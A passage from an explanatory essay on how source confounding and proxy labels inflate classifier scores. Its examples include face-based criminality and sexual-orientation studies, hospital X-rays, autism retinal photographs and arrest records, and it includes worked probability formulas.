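The experiment is only indirect evidence about the original studies. Bowyer and colleagues didn't run Hashemi and Hall's network or Wu and Zhang's, and they took their non-criminal faces from a different collection. Either network might have used some real difference between the people as well as traces of the source. But both studies relied on a held-out score, and the experiment shows that a program that can't recognise criminals can get a score nearly as high as Hashemi and Hall's and higher than Wu and Zhang's. Hashemi and Hall could have checked for this by testing their network on faces from a sixth collection. According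 to Bowyer and colleagues, none of the papers that claim to read criminality from faces includes such a check.

Computer-vision researchers had known about the danger for years. Bowyer and colleagues cite work from about a decade earlier by Torralba and Efros, who found that standard classifiers could often identify which research dataset a picture belonged to.

### Relatives and X-rays

The same thing can happen when nobody disputes the labels. Researchers trained programs to recognise relatives using KinFaceW-II, a dataset of paired parent and child faces, with 250 pairs for each of the four combinations, such as father and daughter. Bowyer and colleagues describe how Lopez and others noticed that the two faces in each pair came from a single photograph. Lopez's team tried a measure that compares only the colours of two pictures, and it recognised relatives better than several published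 algorithms. The team recommended that researchers stop using the dataset for this purpose.

The source of a medical image usually makes one label more likely without guaranteeing it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2 per cent of the X-rays were labelled pneumonia, compared with only 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The hospitals' X-rays were also easy to tell apart. A network trained to identify the hospital was right about 22,050 of 22,062 test X-rays from the NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai.

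If s stands for the source of a picture, the chance that a picture with features x has the label 1 is

P(L=1|x) = Σ P(L=1|x, s) P(s|x),

added up over all the sources. When the picture reveals its source, P(s|x) is 1 for that source and 0 for the rest, which leaves only P(L=1|x, s), the chance of the label given both the picture and the hospital. Training pushes the network towards this value, so the same faint shadow should produce a higher score in an X-ray from Mount Sinai than in one from the NIH. In Hashemi and Hall's collection, P(L=1|x, s) is 1 for every NIST picture and 0 for every other picture, so the face has nothing left to add.

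Zech and colleagues worked out how far the hospital alone could go. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861 on the test set. The counts for the two hospitals' full collections come close to this figure. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20.1 per cent of those without. Suppose someone picks one of each at random:

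- The chance that the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH is 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731, and the rule then ranks them correctly.
- The chance of the reverse is 0.085 × 0.201 = 0.017, and the rule then ranks them wrongly.
- In the remaining 0.252 of cases, both X-rays come from the same hospital and the rule has to guess.

The AUC is therefore 0.731 + 0.252/2, or 0.857. In general, if a yes-or-no clue applies to a share a of one group and a share b of the other, its AUC is (1 + a − b)/2.

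The network that Zech and colleagues trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients within it, so these two figures are a better guide to how well the network detected pneumonia. On X-rays from the third system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815, although this estimate is rough because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

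Zech and colleagues also tested this explanation experimentally. They drew samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and changed only how common pneumonia was in each sample. When it was equally common in both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score rose on the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance at a new hospital, which can have other causes. For example, the labels may have differed, because two different programs had extracted them from radiologists' reports at the NIH and Mount Sinai, while people had labelled the Indiana X-rays by hand.

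The COVID-19 pandemic soon brought more extreme cases, because many datasets combined X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one place with X-rays of other people from another. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) warns that some of these datasets took their comparison X-rays from children aged five or younger, while the COVID-19 patients in one widely used collection had an average age of 54. A network could then separate the two groups by recognising a child's ribcage. In work the same paper cites, a network identified the source dataset more than 90 per cent of the time from only the border of the X-ray, which contains no sign of disease.

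Scores fell when researchers tested such networks on X-rays from other sources. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) lists earlier studies with results as high as an AUC of 0.94 or an accuracy of 96 per cent, all on test X-rays from the same sources as the training ones. Its own model had an AUC of 0.63 on a source it hadn't seen. The models differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* tested the same models on a second dataset and found that they lost half of their predictive performance. Models trained on a dataset from a single region, which its researchers had expected to be safer, also did well on held-out X-rays from that dataset and badly on others.

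In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, researchers cropped the X-rays to the lungs and avoided the large age differences, but their networks still used traces of the source. One possible reason they give is that a hospital may keep one X-ray machine for its COVID-19 ward, so the traces that machine leaves in its images reveal the diagnosis. More recently, *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) notes that glaucoma programs that score well on their own data still tend to do worse on photographs from elsewhere. Earlier work attributes this to differences in cameras, in how common the disease is and in labelling.

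### One hospital, two rooms

An obvious remedy is to collect all the pictures in one place, as a team at Severance Hospital in Seoul did for a study published in December 2023. *Retinal Photographs Viable for Autism Spectrum Disorder Screening* (2023), a news report on the study, describes networks trained to recognise autism from photographs of the back of the eye. The team used 1,890 photographs of 958 children and adolescents, half with an autism diagnosis and half with typical development, and matched the two groups by age and sex. The team reported a perfect AUC of 1.00, even when the networks received only a tenth of each image.

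But the hospital had photographed the two groups over different periods and in different rooms. According to MDLinx's *AI is diagnosing autism spectrum disorder*, the pictures of autistic participants dated from April to October 2022, while those of the comparison group dated from December 2007 to February 2023. Any photograph from before April 2022 therefore belonged to the comparison group, and if the hospital had changed a camera or its settings over those fifteen years, the change would help to predict the label. The study, as quoted in Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *About Those “AI Can Diagnose Autism!” Claims* (2024), says that staff photographed the autistic participants in "a space dedicated to their needs", with their caregivers present, and everyone else in a general eye-examination room.

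The perfect score is itself a reason for doubt, as Thinking Person's Guide argues. Doctors diagnose autism from behaviour, and they miss some people. If one in a hundred of the 479 comparison participants had undiagnosed autism, a program that really detected the condition would have flagged about five of them and lost its perfect score. The network instead agreed with the doctors about everyone. (The researchers had chosen autistic participants with high scores for severity, which would make them easier to recognise but wouldn't explain why nobody in the comparison group looked autistic.)

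Thinking Person's Guide calls it obvious that the networks recognised the room. Some difference in how the hospital took the pictures is the most likely explanation, but the critic didn't test the networks, so the only evidence for it is the score and the study's design. The result with a tenth of the image is consistent with autism showing in one small part of the retina, but also with a camera or lamp leaving traces across the whole picture.

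A picture can also show what the photographer suspected. The same article describes an early skin-cancer program by Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist, which seemed to match doctors until he noticed that it was detecting rulers. Dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside a lesion to record its size when they think it may be cancerous. The ruler would therefore help predict the diagnosis even if every picture came from the same clinic and camera.

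### Photographs that people choose themselves

Source confounding can occur even within a single source if people make the pictures differently depending on the label. Research on criminal faces gives some idea of how much difference a common source makes. Bowyer and colleagues describe a Cornell University study in which volunteers seemed able to pick out criminals, but the criminals appeared in mugshots and the others were students photographed on campus. In a later Cornell study that took all its photographs from one source, people still did better than chance, but only slightly.

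The best-known dispute over pictures from one source concerns sexual orientation. In 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, a faculty member at Stanford's business school, announced that a neural network could detect whether people were gay or straight from their faces. They used 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating website. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, their classifier picked out the gay man 81 per cent of the time. For women the figure was 71 per cent, and with five photographs of each person the figures rose to 91 and 83 per cent. (These figures are AUCs, given as percentages.)

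All the photographs came from one website, so differences between websites couldn't reveal the label. But the site's users had chosen their own pictures, clothes and poses with particular viewers in mind. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argued in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that these choices could account for the result.

In a survey, 8,000 Americans answered 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits, along with questions about gender and sexual orientation. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women. Gay men and women wore glasses more often and were more likely to say that they liked how they looked in them. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75 per cent more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache. But among men in their forties, those attracted to men had as much facial hair as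 other men. This pattern fits a difference in fashion better than Wang and Kosinski's suggestion that gay men had less facial hair because of lower exposure to male hormones before birth.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then tried to guess orientation without any photographs. In the simplest version, they compared one straight woman with one lesbian, guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and tossed a coin if both or neither did. They were right 63 per cent of the time. By the same formula as for the two hospitals, the share who wore eyeshadow was about 26 percentage points higher among straight women than among lesbians. Adding six more questions, about make-up, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raised accuracy to 70 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the network.

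The survey by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues shows that a few choices about appearance carry about as much information about the label as the network extracted from one photograph of a woman. It doesn't show that the network used those choices, because the survey covered different women from those on the dating site. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also gave no comparable figure for men, for whom the network did better.

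They proposed that camera angle explained the difference in face shape. A photograph taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and they thought straight men tended to hold the camera lower than gay men. In Wang and Kosinski's composite pictures, the nostrils were more visible on the straight man than on the gay man, as they would be if the camera were lower. This is a plausible reading of four blended faces, but they didn't measure the angles in the original photographs.

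In *Author Note*, last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang conceded that gay and straight people groom themselves differently. They had noticed that the lesbians in their sample wore less eye make-up and smiled less than the straight women, and that straight men and lesbians tended to wear baseball caps. But they maintained that the faces also differed in shape. Predictions based on the outline of the face alone were over 70 per cent accurate for men and over 60 per cent accurate for women.

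Facial outlines are Kosinski and Wang's best evidence, because an outline contains no eyeshadow or glasses. But an outline also changes when the camera moves up or down. Kosinski and Wang replied that they had used a network trained to recognise the same person in different pictures, which should make it focus on features that stay the same. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, however, report a test by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, which showed that the network's output still contained information about expression and pose. Using that output, a simple classifier could tell a happy expression from a neutral one 92 per cent of the time, and it picked out the faces turned to the right in a set of 576 pictures without a mistake.

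Kosinski and Wang's other checks leave the same gap. Their classifier did about as well on Facebook profile pictures, but people choose those too. Their heat maps show that it relied on the face and ignored the background, but make-up, glasses and smiles are all on the face. They also point out that human judges did no better with these photographs than earlier judges did with standardised laboratory ones, which suggests that the pictures weren't unusually revealing. But they also say that people may miss cues that an algorithm can detect.

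Evidence from human judges suggests that the choice of picture matters. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an early study in which participants identified gay men from Facebook photographs with about 58 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 52 per cent when the researchers used pictures posted by the men's friends.

Kosinski and Wang list two later studies by other teams as successful replications. A replication shows that the method works again on similar photographs, but it may still work because of grooming. The title of one of the two, Dawei Wang's *Presentation in self-posted facial images can expose sexual orientation*, emphasizes presentation, as the critics did.

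Much of the disagreement is about the target. Kosinski and Wang say that they wanted to warn people that existing software could expose their orientation, and that the danger remains even if the differences come entirely from grooming. They are right, because someone who wants to identify gay users of a website doesn't care whether a program relies on eyeshadow or jawbones. For that purpose, the photographs are a fair sample, and the cues that people choose are legitimate evidence. But Kosinski and Wang also took the results as support for a theory about hormones before birth. Make-up and camera angles are confounders for that claim, so the accuracy figure supports the warning much better than the theory. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object more broadly that studies of this kind strip the context from something social by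 nature.

### Faces of people who don't exist

In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) used AI-generated faces instead of pictures of real people. They asked vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text, to edit the faces. One request was to make the person look like someone with a criminal record, and another was to make them look like someone without one. They then trained a separate classifier to tell the two sets of edited pictures apart.

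The classifier was right about 97 per cent of the time on pictures generated by an OpenAI model, the same score that Hashemi and Hall had reported. The people in the pictures were not real, so none of them had a criminal record. The researchers looked at the images and found that the OpenAI model had given the "criminals" mugshot backgrounds and police placards.

The researchers changed the request to forbid text, placards and anything resembling a booking photograph. The classifier's accuracy fell to 86 per cent for the OpenAI model and from 83 to 77 per cent for Google's Gemini, although the results varied so much between runs that the smaller drop may be chance. When they split pictures made with the same request into two halves, the classifier did little better than chance at telling which half a picture came from. So the models still drew the two kinds of people differently without the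 obvious giveaways, and since the people were invented, the difference could only come from the appearance the models associate with criminals. An open model called Qwen drew the two kinds of people much more alike, and the classifier scored only 54 per cent on its pictures from the original request.

Datta and colleagues did the same with requests to make people look gay or straight. Both the OpenAI model and Gemini refused to guess a person's orientation from a photograph, but they often agreed to edit one, and the classifier could tell the "gay" and "straight" versions apart 83 to 88 per cent of the time. Cropping the pictures to the face made almost no difference, but expression had a larger effect. In a small set of pictures from the OpenAI model, the mouths in the "gay" versions were wider and more open. When the researchers kept only the middle 60 per cent of pictures by how open the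 mouth was, the classifier's accuracy was 72 per cent.

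## Does a conviction or an arrest measure crime?

Bowyer and colleagues suggest a fairer test of whether faces reveal criminality than comparing police photographs with web portraits. A researcher could take group photographs, of sports teams or bands for example, and crop out pairs of similar-looking people, one with a criminal record and one without. Both faces in a pair would share the same camera, lighting and occasion. A classifier that could still tell which person had a record would probably have found a difference between the people. But its label would still be a criminal record, which depends partly on the decisions of police, prosecutors and courts.

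### From an act to a record

An act is an offence only if a law forbids it. Somebody then has to notice it, usually a victim who reports it or an officer who sees it. The police have to identify a suspect and decide to make an arrest. Arrest records therefore omit unnoticed offences and offenders the police can't find, and they include people arrested by mistake. A prosecutor then decides whether to bring a charge, and may drop a weak case even if the suspect is guilty. Finally, the accused pleads guilty or goes to trial, where a court may convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one.

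In the United States, roughly 95 per cent of convictions come from plea deals, according to figures that Bowyer and colleagues cite. A guilty plea isn't proof of guilt, because some innocent people accept these deals. Among people whose convictions later proved to be wrong, 15 per cent had pleaded guilty, including 49 per cent of those convicted of manslaughter and 66 per cent of those convicted of drug crimes. These percentages cover only known wrongful convictions, so they don't measure how many convictions are wrong.

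The effect on a classifier takes one line to write down. Let c(x) be the chance that an offender with features x ends up with the label "criminal", and w(x) the chance that an innocent person with those features does. Then

P(L=1|x) = c(x) P(Y=1|x) + w(x) P(Y=0|x).

If the conviction rates for offenders (c) and non-offenders (w) are the same for everyone, and c is larger than w, the classifier underestimates how many offenders there are but still ranks people correctly by their chance of having offended. If c varies with appearance, the ranking can go wrong too. Suppose 5 per cent of tidy people and 5 per cent of scruffy people have committed an offence, and courts convict 20 per cent of the tidy offenders and 40 per cent of the scruffy ones. Leaving wrongful convictions aside, the label is twice as common among scruffy people, and a classifier will reproduce that difference even though the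 two groups offend at the same rate.

Face studies have used "criminal" for people who were wanted, arrested or convicted. The police suspect a wanted person, but a court may never have heard the case. An arrested person may be released without charge. Only a conviction means that a court has found the person guilty. In their abstract, Wu and Zhang describe their criminals as convicted, but 45 per cent of the photographs were published pictures of wanted suspects. Some of these men may already have had convictions, but a wanted notice doesn't show that.

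Hashemi and Hall used mugshots, which American police take after an arrest. Bowyer and colleagues searched the guide to the mugshot collection for the words "criminal", "convicted" and "guilty" and found none of them. They also point out that police arrested Rosa Parks, Martin Luther King and John Lewis for peaceful protests against unjust laws, and that their mugshots are easy to find online. The "non-criminal" label is also unreliable, because nobody can verify that everyone given it has never committed a crime.

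### Five photographs of one person

Bowyer and colleagues doubt that even a researcher who knew everything could sensibly label five hypothetical photographs of the same person. In A, the person has never thought of committing a crime. In B, they have decided to commit one. In C, they have committed it but haven't been caught. In D, they are serving a sentence, and in E, they have served it and been released. Each way of labelling the photographs requires a different belief about faces.

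| Pictures labelled "criminal" | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| A to E | Some people are born criminals, and their faces show it |
| B to E | Deciding to commit a crime changes the face |
| C to E | Committing the crime changes the face |
| D and E | Conviction changes the face |
| D only | Conviction changes the face, and release changes it back |

The top row is Lombroso's discredited theory. Bowyer and colleagues know of nobody who defends the idea that a conviction alters the face.

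They add that the law varies by place and time. When they wrote in 2020, US federal law prohibited cannabis, but about fifteen states had decriminalised its recreational use. A cannabis user's face doesn't change when the user crosses a state line or the state changes its law. The law also varies for much more serious acts. American states made rape within marriage a crime at different times between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, and "stand your ground" laws can determine whether a killing is a crime.

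These arguments defeat the idea of a fixed facial mark of crime, but they don't exclude a weak statistical correlation. A researcher could take five photographs of a man who has a heart attack at 60, some from before it and some from after, and label them all "heart patient" without believing that anyone is born a heart patient or that the attack changed his face. The label could still correlate with facial appearance, because faces show age and weight, which are related to heart disease. Bowyer and colleagues accept that programs can estimate age and body mass from a face with reasonable accuracy.

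Faces also show sex, which is related to arrest. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where 79 per cent of the people arrested were men. If half of the county's residents are men, a program that recognised men and nothing else would have an AUC of about 0.64 at telling arrested people from residents in general. (Sex can't explain Wu and Zhang's result, because all their photographs showed men.)

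Laws differ between countries, but a feature could still correlate with robbery in many of them, because robbery is illegal almost everywhere. A single score for "criminality", however, couldn't be right under every law. Bowyer and colleagues say that no general version of the problem can have a useful solution, and they may well be right. Whether a feature correlates weakly with one kind of offence is a narrower question that only evidence can settle.

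### Which faces do courts convict?

If faces did help to predict convictions, the courts might be the reason. Bergstrom and West mainly attributed Wu and Zhang's result to smiling, but they also suggested that the classifier might have learned which facial features make a judge or jury convict. They thought this more plausible than a link between faces and criminal tendencies, and cited research in which juries were more likely to find unattractive defendants guilty. They acknowledged that most such research comes from the United States, whose courts work differently from China's.

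Wu and Zhang had promoted their method as free of human prejudice, writing that a computer has "no biases whatsoever due to past experience, race, religion" and so on. If Bergstrom and West are right, the computer would have copied the courts' prejudices. This explanation fits the wanted suspects less well, since a court may not have tried them. Any prejudice in their case would have had to enter earlier, through a witness or a police officer.

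The evidence on appearance and verdicts is mixed. *The relationship between facial attractiveness and perceived guilt across types of crime* (Kramer, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) summarises studies of real cases. People rated the faces of prisoners sentenced to death as less trustworthy than those of prisoners serving life, although at least one study disputes this. More attractive defendants received lighter sentences, and attractive women were less likely to be arrested and convicted. Most of these findings, however, concern sentencing, which happens only after a court has decided on guilt. In some laboratory studies, volunteers acting as jurors thought unattractive defendants seemed guiltier, while other studies found little or no difference.

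Kramer and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 83 people watched silent five-second clips of 60 smartly dressed white men speaking in court, each with a sentence or two about a robbery, a sexual assault or a murder. The participants rated each man's guilt from 0 to 9, and another 31 people rated how attractive the men were. Attractiveness made no significant difference to the guilt ratings. The participants had no evidence about any of the cases, so appearance could influence them more than it would in a trial. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect of attractiveness, but not against an effect of other features.

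Ludwig and Mullainathan provide better evidence that a classifier can learn how officials react to faces. Their label was a judge's decision to jail someone before trial, not a conviction. But the sheriff's office takes a front-facing photograph of everyone it books, against a grey background, so the source of the picture doesn't reveal the label. They trained a neural network on 22,696 cases from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on 9,604 cases involving other people. Judges had jailed 23 per cent of the defendants.

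The network predicted the judge's decision from the photograph alone with an AUC of 0.625. Adding the charge, criminal record, age and sex raised the AUC to 0.780. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of face scores 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The difference in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

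Sex, age, race, skin tone, ratings of traits such as attractiveness and trustworthiness, and people's guesses about the judge's decision together explained only 22 per cent of the variation in the face scores. To find out what else mattered, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated pairs of artificial mugshots that differed mainly in their score, and asked volunteers to describe the difference. The volunteers noticed differences in how well groomed the person was and how heavy their face was. In the real cases, judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 percentage points less often than the thinnest-faced.

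Ludwig and Mullainathan state that they are predicting judges' decisions, not defendants' behavior. Naming the label "dangerous" instead of "jailed" would not have changed the network or its score. Their AUC is far below the 0.954 that Wu and Zhang reported. The comparison is rough because the labels differ, but it suggests that officials' reactions to faces are unlikely to account for such a high score unless the source of the photographs also contributed.

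In 2017, Wu and Zhang admitted that they shouldn't have taken convictions as "ground truth", meaning labels that researchers treat as correct. They still maintained that well-trained experts could make legal decisions without regard to a defendant's looks, and that scientific methods could deal with both random and systematic errors in the labels. But to correct systematic errors, a researcher needs some idea of how c(x) and w(x) vary with appearance, which a collection of only faces and convictions can't provide.

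### When the judge's decision hides the outcome

The judges in Mecklenburg County might have had a good reason to react to faces if faces helped predict who would commit another crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan checked this against records of new arrests before trial. Among released defendants, each extra percentage point of face score was associated with a 0.61-point higher risk of rearrest, which implies a difference of about 13 points between the highest and lowest quarters. Most of the relationship remained after they controlled for sex, age, skin tone and rated traits.

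The scores were therefore correlated with arrests, which the five photographs do not rule out, but they may not be correlated with crime. The police decide whom to arrest, and if they react to faces as judges do, people with high scores will be arrested more often even if they behave like everyone else. Ludwig and Mullainathan also had no outcome for defendants held in jail, who could not be rearrested while awaiting trial.

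Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because they exist only for cases on which someone acted in a particular way. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its main example. Courts want to predict whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit a crime if released, but past decisions to jail people have hidden the answer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses this as a product. With Y for whether a defendant would be rearrested if released, and Z equal to 1 if the judge releases them and 0 otherwise, the label is

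L = Z × Y.

The label L is 0 for everyone in jail, whatever they would have done if released. In the Mecklenburg data, the rearrest rate is about 33 per cent among people whom judges released, but 25 per cent if people in jail count as not rearrested.

Counting jailed defendants as not rearrested can make a classifier learn the opposite of what judges believe. Suppose tidy and scruffy defendants both have a 33 per cent risk of rearrest, and judges jail 10 per cent of the tidy ones and 30 per cent of the scruffy ones. The recorded rearrest rates will be about 30 per cent for the tidy and 23 per cent for the scruffy, so scruffy defendants will look safer because judges jailed more of them. Leaving out everyone in jail avoids this error but can introduce another. Judges hear from police and lawyers as well as reading the file, so a defendant they release may differ in risk from one they jail,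 even if the two have the same record and similar faces.

Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore asked how different the people in jail would have to be for the judges' reactions to make sense. Each extra point of predicted rearrest risk raised the chance of jail by 0.61 points, and each extra point of face score raised it by 0.70. If judges used the face only as a sign of risk, a point of face score would have to bring 0.6963/0.6103 = 1.14 points of risk. Among the 76.7 per cent of defendants whom judges released, it brought 0.6127. For the average over all defendants to reach 1.14, the figure A for those in jail would have to satisfy

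0.767 × 0.6127 + 0.233 × A = 1.141,

which gives A = 2.88. The rearrest risks of the highest and lowest quarters of face scores would then differ by 59 points among people in jail. The difference between people arrested for felonies and for lesser crimes is 7.8 points. Ludwig and Mullainathan found this implausible and tentatively concluded that the judges were making mistakes. If police also react to faces, the true link with crime is weaker than 0.61, which would strengthen their conclusion.

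Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, even if the predictions rest on a real correlation.

### Arrests compared with offences

Researchers need another record of offences to check how well arrests measure offending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) uses about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. The selected incidents had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The paper calculates how often the police made an arrest.

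| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

The gap is small for murder and rape and large for robbery and assault. In these figures, arrest records miss a larger share of Black offenders than of white ones. This may be surprising, given the common concern, described in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), that police focus on poorer neighbourhoods and so bias crime data against Black Americans.

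Much of the gap in arrest rates comes from where the crimes happened. In Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders than for Black offenders. Police made an arrest in 26 per cent of cases in Memphis and 54 per cent in the Nashville area, and the rates for Black and white offenders were similar within each area. But Memphis had 51 per cent of the state's incidents with Black offenders and 5 per cent of those with white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

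Arrest can be a poor measure of the offence even when the gap between groups is small. Nearly three-quarters of the rapes in the data led to no arrest, so a label based on arrest would mark most of the offenders as innocent, whatever their race. The true share of rapes without an arrest is probably higher, because the data exclude unreported rapes. Other weaknesses are that some arrests were of the wrong person, most Hispanic people are counted as white, and some police forces may not have submitted incidents that ended without an arrest.

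A survey of victims can include crimes the police never heard about. Beck (2021), in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, compared FBI arrest figures with a US government survey of 151,055 households. Victims of rape, robbery and aggravated assault described 35.9 per cent of offenders as Black. The share was 42.8 per cent in incidents reported to the police, and 36.1 per cent among people arrested. For white people, the three figures were 43.8, 40.9 and 38.7 per cent. The differences from the arrest figures weren't statistically significant, and Beck concluded that police had arrested Black and white people in proportion to their involvement in these crimes.

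The fall from 42.8 to 36.1 per cent is in the same direction as the gap that Fogliato and colleagues found, though the fall could be due to chance. Hispanic people made up 21.4 per cent of arrests but only 12 per cent of offenders in reported incidents, perhaps partly because victims didn't always recognise an offender as Hispanic. Even where a group's share of arrests matches its share of offenders, that doesn't show that the police arrested the right people.

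Victims report most violent crimes to the police, but officers look for speeding drivers themselves. Pradhi Aggarwal and colleagues measured speeding directly in *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025). They matched location data for 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida with state records of speeding tickets. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to get a ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed. According to Beckwith's summary of the study, *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida*, the groups didn't differ significantly in accidents or repeat offences, which makes it less likely that the minority drivers drove more dangerously in some other way.

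Speeding tickets therefore overstate offending by minority drivers relative to white drivers, while robbery arrests understate offending by Black people relative to white people. If a dataset combined both kinds of record under the label "offender", the direction of its bias would depend on how many of each it contained.

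## When does a proxy label mislead, and when is it harmless?

The formula for convictions works for any yes-or-no label, whether it records an arrest, a diagnosis or a manager's opinion. Take everyone with features x, and let p(x) be the share of them for whom the target is true. (In the sofa example, p stood for the classifier's output.) Let s(x) be the chance that a true case gets the label 1, and f(x) the chance that a false case does. Out of 1,000 such people, 1,000 × p(x) are true cases, and a share s(x) of those have the label 1. The other 1,000 × (1 − p(x)) are false cases, and a share f(x) of those have it too. Adding the two and dividing by 1,000 gives

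P(L=1|x) = s(x)p(x) + f(x)(1 − p(x)).

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove the same result in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, with 1 − s(x) and f(x) as the chances that a correct label gets flipped. A classifier with enough data estimates the left-hand side, but its designers want p(x). How much the difference matters depends on whether s and f vary from person to person, and on how the designers use the scores.

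### Equal error rates keep the order

If s and f are the same for everyone, the formula becomes a straight line:

P(L=1|x) = f + (s − f)p(x).

Suppose s is 0.6 and f is 0.05. People whose true chances are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 then get scores of 0.16, 0.325 and 0.49. All three scores are too low but in the right order. For any two people, the gap between their scores is s − f times the gap between their true chances, so the order is right whenever s is larger than f. If s equals f, the label carries no information about the target, and if s is smaller than f, the ranking is reversed.

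A hospital that gives its 100 programme places to the 100 patients with the highest scores would therefore choose the right people. But flagging every score above 0.5 would miss the person with an 80 per cent chance of being a true case. The cut-off would have to be 0.325 to flag everyone who is more likely than not to be a true case.

*Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks examples. When error rates are constant, training for a high AUC on the faulty labels also leads towards a high AUC on the correct ones, although the errors can still make learning harder when data are limited.

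The simplest case is f = 0, where every label of 1 is correct but some true cases have the label 0. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list diagnosed diseases, while many people have diabetes without knowing it. If every diabetic had the same chance s of a diagnosis, dividing the classifier's scores by s would give the true probabilities. But Bekker and Davis point out that whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on symptom severity and socioeconomic status.

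### How the order can reverse

Suppose 1,000 people with criminal records live in each of two areas. Those who reoffend commit one offence each, and the police never arrest the wrong person. Fewer people reoffend in area A than in area B, but area A's police solve twice the share of offences.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 (30%) | 400 (40%) |
| Offences that lead to arrest | 60% | 30% |
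| People rearrested | 180 (18%) | 120 (12%) |
| People rearrested if 50% of offences led to arrest in both areas | 150 (15%) | 200 (20%) |

If people in area A reoffend less than people in area B but are rearrested more because police detect more of their offences, a classifier trained on rearrest will wrongly rate them as riskier. If police detected 50 per cent of reoffending in both areas, the classifier's scores would be half the true risk, but it would correctly rate people in area B as riskier.

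The order reverses when s is more than 40/30, or 1.33, times as large in A as in B. Differences this large do occur. In the FBI data that Fogliato and colleagues analysed, the arrest rate for robbery was 1.9 times as high for white offenders as for Black offenders.

A held-out test wouldn't reveal the reversal. Suppose a program uses only the area where each person lives and ranks everyone in A above everyone in B. Area A has 60 per cent of the people who were rearrested and 48 per cent of those who weren't, so the program's AUC for rearrest is 0.559, by the formula used for the two hospitals. Its AUC for actual reoffending is 0.445, which is worse than guessing.

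False positives can also distort the results. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the label recorded whether a claim contained any inaccuracy, including honest mistakes. Suppose 2 per cent of claimants in each of two groups commit fraud and the label catches all of them, but honest mistakes appear in 5 per cent of the other claims in the first group and 15 per cent in the second, whose members find the form harder to fill in. The label will be 1 for 6.9 per cent of the first group and 16.7 per cent of the second, so a classifier would rate the second group as more than twice as likely to commit fraud. When the target is rare, even a small false positive rate f matters a great deal, because it applies to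 almost everyone.

The figures in this example are invented, but according to Coston, independent investigations found that the real algorithm's errors varied systematically with characteristics such as age and disability.

### Errors that vary without doing harm

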